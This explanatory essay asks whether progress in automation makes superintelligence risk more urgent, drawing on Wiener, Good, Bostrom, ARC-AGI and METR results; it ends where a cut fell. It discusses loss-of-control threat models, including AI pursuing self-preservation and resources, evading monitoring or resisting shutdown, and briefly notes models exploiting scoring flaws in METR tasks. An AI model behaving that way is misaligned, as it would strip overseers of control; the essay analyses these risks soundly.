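# Does Near-Term Progress in Automation Make Superintelligence Risk More Urgent?

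## What the question asks, and how it arose

Automation is the use of machines to do tasks that people did before. These tasks may be physical, such as welding a car door, or mental, such as adding up a supermarket bill. Machines take over more of this work each year. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some mathematicians, philosophers and engineers have seen this progress as a sign that machines are getting closer to outthinking people, who would then lose control of them. Others reply that even great skill at one job is almost no evidence of that danger.

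The debate reached the US Congress in 2026. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would introduce a bill to ban superintelligent AI. In November, Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes the new calls for a halt that followed, which added to a recent warning from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act.

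### The terms

A narrow AI is competent at only one task or a small family of tasks. The chess program on a phone, for example, beats nearly everyone who plays against it but can do nothing else. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that how good a system is and how broad it is are separate matters. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were fairly general even though they were barely articulate.

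General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform roughly the full range of human mental tasks. A person, for example, can keep accounts, plan a journey, pick up some Spanish and tell when a friend is upset. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would be a machine with that ability. Whether AGI exists depends heavily on the definition used, and under this one its existence is at best disputed. OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent when it released its model Astra in September 2026. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that it came earlier, with the first language models. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who made AGI their cause in the 1990s, has used Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, but faster. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities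 of humans.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly all mental tasks. It does not exist. Elon Musk announced on 22 November 2026 that it does, but El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model and offered no specific evidence. He was responding to a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. Common Dreams described the claim as unverified. Even a correct proof would show superhuman work in only one field, which falls short of the definition. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon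 Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a reader's fair objection that the 17-year-old has also had 17 years of training.

Superintelligence risk is the chance that a superintelligent AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Neither has happened. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* summarises the International AI Safety Report 2026 as finding that current systems cannot evade monitoring, pursue long-term plans and resist shutdown well enough to cause a loss of control. Estimates of the risk are personal judgments, because there are no past cases from which to calculate it. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and Hinton puts the chance that it ever does so at 10 to 20%.

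### What "more urgent" can mean

A risk can become more urgent because it is more probable, because it is nearer, or because there is less time left to prepare for it. These can change separately. If engineers discover that their favourite method of controlling AI systems fails on the more capable ones, disaster becomes more likely, but superintelligence need not be any nearer. If researchers find a much cheaper way to train AI, the danger is nearer but may be no greater. And if a safety law that everyone expected to take three years takes ten, there is less time to prepare even though the technology has not advanced.

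Three terms help to keep this straight. The arrival date is the uncertain date at which AI of a stated level first exists. The lead time is the time that people need to prepare adequate safeguards, technical and political. The act-by date is the last date at which they can start and still finish in time:

act-by date = arrival date − lead time

A risk is urgent when its act-by date, which is the arrival date minus the lead time needed to prepare, is near or past. Suppose, for illustration, that the lead time is ten years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks superintelligence could emerge within one to ten years, according to CBS News. If it arrives at the end of that range, in 2036, the act-by date is 2026, and if it arrives any earlier, preparation should already have begun. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2056 gets an act-by date of 2046 and can reasonably attend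 to other things first. But if the lead time is thirty years, that person's act-by date is also 2026. Public debate focuses on the arrival date, although the lead time affects the act-by date just as much and no one has measured it.

Because the arrival date is uncertain, the act-by date is too. The chance that the act-by date has already passed equals the chance that superintelligence arrives within one lead time from today. Someone who thinks safeguards take ten years, and who sees a 15% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2036, must also accept a 15% chance that work started now will finish too late, even if their best guess for arrival is 2060. A distant best guess therefore does not settle whether to prepare. Subtracting the lead time from the arrival date does not settle it either, because that leaves out how likely harm is once superintelligence arrives.

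### The argument as a chain

The case for treating automation as a reason to act has five steps:

1. Automation is advancing.
2. The advance bears on general ability, or on the power of AI systems to act in the world.
3. Superintelligence therefore comes sooner, or does more harm when it comes.
4. Adequate preparation takes a long time.
5. So policy should act now.

Hardly anyone denies that automation is advancing, though LeCun's remark about cars shows that it advances much faster in some places than in others. Critics usually dispute the step from automation to general ability. Mitchell rejects it because today's systems are so far from human capabilities. So does Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, who told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the entire Internet before it could reason. But their objection addresses only one of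 the two alternatives in the second step. A system with patchy abilities can still gain robots, network connections and permissions, and any later, more capable system would inherit them.

Other critics accept that machines could reach general ability but dispute the third step. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, collects several of their objections. The economist Robin Hanson argues that intelligence is a name for having many good mental modules, so a project could not leave the rest of the world behind by improving any one thing. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, suggested that growing complexity might limit both machines and humans. Both objections concern whether, and how fast, a machine could far surpass people. If either is right, more automation might produce many more useful machines without leading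 to superintelligence.

Few people openly reject the claim that preparation takes a long time. The AI Futures Project accuses the AI industry of having convinced itself that control of superintelligence "can be figured out on the fly", but this is an opponent's description of the industry's view.

The last step, "Policy should act now," follows only if something that policy can do now would help, and the chain does not include that premise. A critic can grant a serious danger and a long lead time and still answer that nobody knows what to work on. Others think the whole chain is misdirected. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith doubts that safety discussions should depend at all on whether AI will soon improve itself explosively.

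### From checkers to Mars

The idea that machines could surpass people and take control is about as old as the computer. In 1951, Alan Turing argued that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments).

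Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tied the worry to automation. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture from December 1959 that *Science* published the following May, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its maker has not put in. His evidence was game-playing programs, especially those for checkers. The simplest kind gives numerical weights to factors such as piece mobility and pieces gained or lost, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time to review past games and work out which weights would have matched the wins. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat its programmer, although it remained clumsy in the endgame.

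Wiener drew two separate worries from this. One was that as machines become more efficient and work at a higher "psychological level", the dominance of the machine that the Victorian writer Samuel Butler had foreseen "comes nearer and nearer". This is the earliest full statement of the question of urgency. Wiener wrote that Butler's catastrophe was approaching but gave no date for it, and he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level "for a long time at least".

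Wiener's other worry is that a machine that acts faster than people can follow may do its damage before they understand that they should stop it. In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and the owner may go bankrupt with a warehouse full of unsellable bottles before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. In another, a machine learns to fight a nuclear war from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win by those rules even as the country is destroyed. Wiener concluded that human understanding of machines has to develop in step with their performance. In present terms, that is a claim about lead time, and it applies even to quite unintelligent machines.

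I. J. Good, a British mathematician, added a mechanism and a date. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he started from the same sort of evidence, programs that played draughts (checkers) and proved elementary theorems. He then argued that because a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, the hard part must be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Going from the lizard to a baby would cost many times more, and going from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would add a small percentage. One could then teach the machine how it was made and ask it to design a better one. Good guessed, wrongly, that all this would happen in 1978. He also foresaw unemployment from robots that the great machines would design and steer, and he admitted that machine intelligence might have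 a ceiling, though he would have bet against it.

The better-known version came three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, so he considered building it urgent. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" in which AI speeds up AI research. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote this condition in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. An online selection, organism.earth's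 *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, omits it but includes his forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century.

Both of Good's dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine. This weakens his method of prediction but not his conditional argument, which is about what happens once such a machine exists. He took draughts and geometry proofs as early steps toward a goal that was near, but the goal was further away than he thought. Anyone who now infers an arrival date from the latest feat of automation is reasoning the same way, and needs a reason to think that this feat is closer to the goal.

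Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) avoids the difficulty because its case for starting work early does not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Bostrom thought it reasonable to believe that human-level machine intelligence had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century, and some chance of arriving much earlier or much later. His case for the danger rests on two theses that Brundage sets out. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a machine as bright as Einstein might care only about counting blades of grass. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources. Together, the theses imply that a superintelligence with a carelessly chosen goal could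 be catastrophic for people even if it had no malice. Bostrom examined the simple remedies and found most of them surprisingly dangerous.

The argument depends on the lead time. As Brundage summarizes Bostrom's book, highly intelligent AI may be decades away or more, but keeping it safe is a large enough problem to warrant serious research today. Newspaper critics who listed the shortcomings of current AI therefore did not answer the book's argument. If Bostrom is right, the case for early research never depended on robots or self-driving cars, and their progress strengthens it only to the extent that it changes estimates of when such AI will arrive or how long the safety work will take. Brundage also found the book short of concrete suggestions for society at large, and none of its better technical ideas was close to use.

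Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said in a February 2015 interview, available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He claimed that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away and that it was "just not productive to work on that right now". To support the first claim, he argued that translation programs had been trained on far more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people, so human learning must run on a very different algorithm. Later that year he told Fortune (2015) that the systems of the day learned to map an input to an output, which he called "such a narrow form of learning".

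Ng is the clearest case of someone who accepts that automation is advancing fast but denies that this brings superintelligence close. He expected smart machines to displace workers faster than industrialisation had displaced farm labourers, and he called that the bigger worry. When he repeated the Mars comparison at a San Francisco conference in March 2016, Higginbotham (2016) reported his remarks under the headline *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

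His evidence has held up unevenly. By learning to predict text, language models have since learned to do many things that nobody directly trained them to do, so "narrow" no longer clearly describes the leading systems. His remark about how much data machines need has held up better, and Bach made nearly the same point eleven years later in his complaint about devouring the Internet.

### Five ways in which automation could matter

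Wiener, Good and Ng disagreed about how the machines of their day were related to the danger. Advances in automation could bear on it in five main ways. They may be evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, without changing the date. AI that does AI research may bring the date forward. Robots may let software act on the physical world without human hands. Connected devices may give a single system access to a great many homes, vehicles and factories at once. And people may come to depend on automated systems so heavily that they can no longer switch them off, which would lengthen the time needed to prepare even if the arrival date stayed the same.

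## Whether narrow progress is progress toward general intelligence

An advance in automation is evidence about the arrival of superintelligence only if the improved skill has some connection to general intelligence. Chess programs get stronger every year, but nobody expects this to make them capable of other work, such as accounting. Progress in language models is harder to dismiss as evidence because these models are no longer clearly narrow.

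### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel noticed that AI researchers who had solved an easy part of a problem tended to assume that they had made progress toward solving the whole. He called this the first-step fallacy, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used it to criticize the field for decades. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) wrote that such thinking "has the idea of a successful last step built in". Calling a result a first step assumes that further steps will lead to the goal, which early progress does not guarantee.

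*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI, and the first is treating narrow progress as progress toward general intelligence. Commentators hailed Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as the first step of an AI revolution. IBM described its later system Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems". The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

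An early success can mislead because its method is useless for the rest of the problem. Deep Blue searched through enormous numbers of chess positions, which helps with similar board games and little else. An early success can also mislead because nearly all the difficulty remains. The expert systems of the 1980s applied rules that human specialists had written down, and they often failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists had also relied on common sense that the rules didn't include.

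The argument shows that early success does not prove an approach will lead to general intelligence, but it does not show that the approach will fail. Dreyfus went further and wrote that there was no reason to think that AI was making progress, or even that it was possible. Claims of that kind have a poor record too. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, made fun of Dreyfus's argument that a computer-controlled mechanical arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Engineers have since built robots that play it. Mitchell (2021) collected optimistic predictions, including one from 2008 by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that machines would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Whether he was wrong now depends on what counts as human level.

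### AlphaGo Zero

People who think narrow skills add up to general intelligence disagree about how. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, saw the mind as a large collection of specialised programs. On that view, which is close to Hanson's idea of mental modules, every new skill supplies another part. The other view is that general ability emerges from one method that works almost everywhere, so the importance of a narrow success depends almost entirely on whether its method carries over to other tasks.

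Supporters of the two views disagreed in October 2017 over AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero started from the rules and learned by playing against itself, whereas earlier versions had started from human experts' games. A neural network proposed moves, a search through possible continuations improved on them, and the network then trained on the improved moves, so the next round of games began with a stronger player. After three days, the program was better at Go than any human.

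Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had long argued with Hanson about "foom", the possibility that one AI system rapidly outgrows the rest of the world. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. Hanson had expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on special components from many companies. AlphaGo Zero was built in one laboratory, and it outperformed earlier versions with a simpler design and without centuries of human Go knowledge. Within about two years, programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than all of them. Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", but argued that if gains in capability have to be slow and piecemeal, Go programs should not have improved this way.

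Hanson replied that computer science has produced many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He had claimed that broad competence takes complicated combinations of such tools, not that researchers had found them all, so finding another is little evidence about whether some last tool will make the combinations unnecessary. He thought progress, averaged over all the domains the economy needs, had been slow enough that human-level AI might take centuries.

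Later events partly supported both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Hanson had admired Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the debate, sides with Yudkowsky on Cyc because modern language models don't need it. But two facts about those models favor Hanson. They learn from the written record of human culture, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without, and several companies make models of similar strength.

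AlphaGo Zero's method proved useful beyond Go but did not lead to general intelligence. DeepMind adapted AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, to search for faster ways of multiplying matrices (AlphaTensor, 2022) and combined the same approach with a language model to prove competition theorems (AlphaProof, 2024). In both cases, as in Go, a computer can check exactly whether an attempt has succeeded. Since 2017, the method has spread to problems of this kind but not to tasks like running a household.

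### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Suppose that two pupils get the same mark in a Spanish exam, one after ten lessons and the other after a thousand. Their skill is equal, but the pupil who needed ten lessons is the better learner. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, builds a definition of intelligence on this difference. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. Without its weighting terms, his formula comes to roughly this:

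intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system knows at the start, experience is the practice it gets, and generalisation difficulty is how much the test differs from that practice.

Skill at a task reveals little about general intelligence on its own, because a developer can produce it by supplying enough data. Chollet imagines a video game program that is hardly more than a lookup table. It stores a good move for each of a vast number of situations, and in a new situation it copies the move from the most similar stored one. With enough entries, it could master the game without learning anything useful elsewhere. OpenAI's program Five comes close to this. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players in a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.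 Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

This also explains why the first-step fallacy is tempting. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning in general. The same inference fails for a machine that acquired the skill in another way. Chollet writes that "there is no clear path from the specific to the general".

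His measure is more useful for forecasting than for judging danger. A system that had acquired every important skill through an enormous amount of training would score poorly on it but could still do great harm. The measure helps with forecasting because a system that learns inefficiently improves only as fast as its developers feed it data, while one that learns efficiently may pick up abilities they never planned.

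### The ARC tests

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure learning of this kind. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules draw only on basic notions such as objects and symmetry, and every puzzle is different, so memorised answers should not help.

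For several years progress was slow. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% by trying huge numbers of small programs. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the breakthrough came when language models learned to reason at length before answering, and the best models have since come close to a perfect score. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, suspects that these scores are partly due to overfitting. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions by computer, and train on the successful reasoning. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 without mentioning ARC or providing the colour code for its grids, the model still used the correct code. *PotARCin* (2026) raises the separate question of whether a model that produces the right grid has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related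 problems.

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to get there. The score depends on the number of moves. For each level that the AI completes,

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

with a cap so that one lucky shortcut cannot dominate, and with more weight on later levels. If the human baseline is 10 moves and the AI takes 100, it gets 1% for that level. A total of, say, 63% therefore does not mean that a system solved 63% of the games. A system that finished every level with about 26% more moves than the baseline would get the same total.

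The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games depends on how the games were chosen. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two finished it.

At the launch, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The foundation tested models without a tailored harness, the software that feeds a model the state of the game and manages its memory. It did so because of an experiment in which a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0.0% on another. Such a jump may reflect the skill of the people who built the harness.

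OpenAI thought the rule made its models look less capable than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official set-up. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low scores to two missing features: keeping the model's earlier reasoning from move to move, and compressing long histories to fit into its memory.

In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which adds the two features OpenAI wanted. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison with Sol's 7.8% is Astra's 62.7%, though many reports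 used the 99.9% figure.

Even that is a very large jump. Memory seems to explain most of the gap between Astra's two scores, since changing the harness still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none". Both features are general-purpose, so they are less suspect than a harness tuned to particular games. With them, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected the number of moves to keep distinguishing people from machines, but that expectation proved wrong within six months.

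ARC Prize nevertheless declines to call Astra AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, and as efficiently. It said at the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. Mike Knoop, another co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". A test of this sort was always better at ruling out general intelligence than at confirming it, so withholding the label doesn't necessarily mean the foundation has raised its standard, although it does replace its tests as machines beat them.

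The number of moves also leaves out money and training. Astra's 62.7% run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game, whereas the human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. The model's training also counts as experience in Chollet's sense, and ARC Prize does not say in its account of the result whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games. The result does show that systems built on language models can work out unfamiliar rules for themselves. It is still unclear whether Astra learns as efficiently as a person when its training is included.

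### What it means when scores rise together

Another way to look for general ability is to see whether progress on one test comes with progress on others. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hardly any model has taken every test, and old tests can't distinguish the best models once those models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method, which gets around these problems by using the tests that models have in common. If one model has taken an easy test and a medium one, and another has taken the medium test and a hard one, the medium test links all the results.

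The calculation assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and it chooses all of these together so that the predicted scores come as close as possible to the real ones:

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty is expected to score 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores rise as capability increases beyond that point. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150. As with IQ, scores are meaningful only relative to one another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* cautions that the size of the intervals comes from the statistical model's assumptions, so equal differences on the index may not reflect equal differences in ability.

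Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and a single number can summarize their general ability only if this is true. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks (1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order). The correlation is nearly as high between benchmarks in different subjects (0.68) as between benchmarks in the same subject (0.79).

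Scores on different benchmarks can be correlated without a single general ability behind them. In a group of children aged five to fifteen, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because older children have larger feet and larger vocabularies. AI models likewise improve at most things with later release dates and more computing power, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models from many different years will show higher correlations for that reason.

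Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce similar data. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers invest in each. Epoch AI looked for the combinations of benchmarks that best explain the differences between models and found that one general component accounted for about half the variance. A much weaker component, of borderline statistical significance, distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were strong at multi-step tasks on a computer and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, so this is weak evidence that skills improve where the developer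 invests.

The pattern may also be changing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) finds that, on four benchmarks, the general component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among models from September 2024 onward, after the first reasoning models appeared. This drop would fit growing specialisation, but the later group contains only four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional. Researchers also disagree about how many abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* cites studies that found one, two and three, and attributes the disagreement to shifting sets of models and to benchmarks that cover too little.

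Which world is real matters a good deal for forecasts. In the deep world, a company that works only on coding may also end up with a model that is better at chemistry and strategy. In the contingent world, progress stays broad only while the money lasts, because developers have to pay for each ability. That could still take AI a very long way. The technology writer Steve Newman, whom Epoch AI quotes, calls it a trillion-dollar question how far developers can get "by simply putting an insane number of things in distribution", which means training on examples of nearly everything.

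The index cannot settle this question. It does not cover abilities that no benchmark tests, and a highly specialised system may get a low value however good it is in its own field.

### LeCun's and Marcus's objections

LeCun and the psychologist Gary Marcus are probably the best-known critics who think language models are the wrong approach to general intelligence, however well they score. LeCun focuses on what a machine can learn from text. He argues that people and animals have a mental model of the world, which lets them foresee that a glass will fall if they push it off the table, and that they plan by trying out actions in that model first. He thinks machines have to learn such a model mainly from video and other sensory data, by predicting the gist of what happens next, and he has started a company that works on this.

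Two of his older arguments have not held up. In a 2022 interview he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a vastly more powerful successor to GPT-3 would never learn it. By 2023 OpenAI's models correctly answered that the object would move. He has also argued that if a model has a probability e of going wrong at each word and can never recover, the chance that an n-word answer is right is (1 − e)ⁿ. At one error per thousand words, a 5,000-word answer would be right less than 1% of the time. But reasoning models can go back over their steps and correct mistakes, and such systems first made headway on ARC-AGI-1 through long reasoning of this kind.

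Since long before there were language models, Marcus's main complaint has been that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples but are unreliable outside them, because they do not represent rules and facts explicitly. He wants hybrids that combine neural networks with the symbols and logic of older AI. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a list of GPT-3's failures of common sense. Given a story in which someone pours a spoonful of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, GPT-3 wrote that the drinker was dead. Later models handle such stories correctly.

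Single examples like these rarely hold for the next generation of models. The general claim is harder to test because outsiders do not know what was in a model's training data. *ARC-AGI-3* made a similar claim in March, that reasoning models can automate any domain in which they have enough knowledge and get exact feedback on whether an answer is right, but show limited ability in novel domains.

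Astra's results count to some extent against both LeCun and Marcus. In the games, it worked out rules that nobody had told it and kept track of them in a compact shorthand it invented, with objects, coordinates and planned moves. This is a model of a world, though a tiny one, and LeCun can fairly answer that a grid with 16 colours and fixed rules is much simpler than a real kitchen. Marcus can say that the shorthand consists of symbols, which he had been asking for, but a language model produced them without the separate logical machinery he thought it would need.

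### Many services and no general agent

Everything so far assumes that superintelligence would be a single machine with general intelligence. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, rejects that assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He starts from the fact that companies produce AI by building services, each of which delivers a definite result, such as a translation or a circuit design, with limited time and resources.

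Developing a new service is also a set of tasks: collecting data, choosing a design, training it, and testing it. As machines take over more of these tasks, new services become cheaper and faster to develop. Eventually the collection of services becomes comprehensive, meaning that for any task, either a service already does it or another service can build one that does. Such a collection could amount to superintelligence, even though no service in it would need goals beyond its own task.

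Like Chollet, Drexler distinguishes learning from competence. In people the two go together, because the person who learns surgery also performs it. In industry, the learning can happen while developers are building a system, and the customer gets a finished product that may learn nothing more.

If Drexler is right, the first-step fallacy is a much weaker objection, because no single program has to go from narrow to general ability. Each new service is progress because it adds to what the collection can do. Much then depends on whether services can handle tasks that are hard to specify, such as deciding what a company should do next, and whether AI can build new services with little human help. Drexler thought such a collection would be easier to control than one agent with long-term goals, because people could inspect the parts and choose how to combine them, but that people could still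 use powerful services to do harm.

The usual objection is that customers will prefer a general agent because it applies what it learned in one task to the next and saves them from dividing up the work and combining the results. Developments since 2019 mostly support this. Specialised models still exist, but Epoch AI describes the field as dominated by models that at least try to "do it all".

One of ARC Prize's experiments with Astra looks like a mixture of the two. The testers gave the model a place to run its own code, and it wrote a separate set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added one for combat and one to predict the guards' movements. These are narrow services, built on demand much as Drexler described. But the general model decided which to build and when to use them, and Drexler's hope of easier control depends on people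 making those decisions.

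## How far current systems are from doing general work

An AI system that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game shows some general ability, but its score does not measure how much of a person's job it could take over. To measure that, researchers have to give AI realistic work and see how much it completes. The best-known attempt is by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR expresses a model's ability as a length of time.

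### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR expects a model with a 50% horizon of two hours to succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself usually works several times faster than the person.

METR's method, explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. The tasks take a programmer anywhere from a few seconds to more than a working day. METR needs this range because no single test is both easy enough for GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for its successors, as Second Thoughts'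 *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out.

METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These professionals average about five years of relevant experience. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow person doesn't distort much. If it has no reliable timings, it uses an estimate.

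Next, the AI model attempts every task six times. METR's staff look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and they correct those scores. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, much as Epoch AI does for its index. If H is the 50% horizon, the curve can be written like this:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ H)^slope)

The slope determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If H is four hours and the slope is 1, the model should complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

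On METR's older set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it did not have an even chance of success on every task of about that length. Among the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at once, so a developer cannot lengthen the horizon by stringing small jobs together. A task that counts as long is more like repairing a complex program in which each fix exposes a new fault.

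### From minutes to a working week

In the three years after GPT-4 came out, the 50% horizon grew from a few minutes to most of a day or more. The values for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from the larger task set that METR (2026) introduced in January. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so its current values for those models differ somewhat.

| Model | Year | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
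|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | too uncertain to use |

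METR's time horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019. The doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about threefold per year before 2024 and about tenfold per year since.

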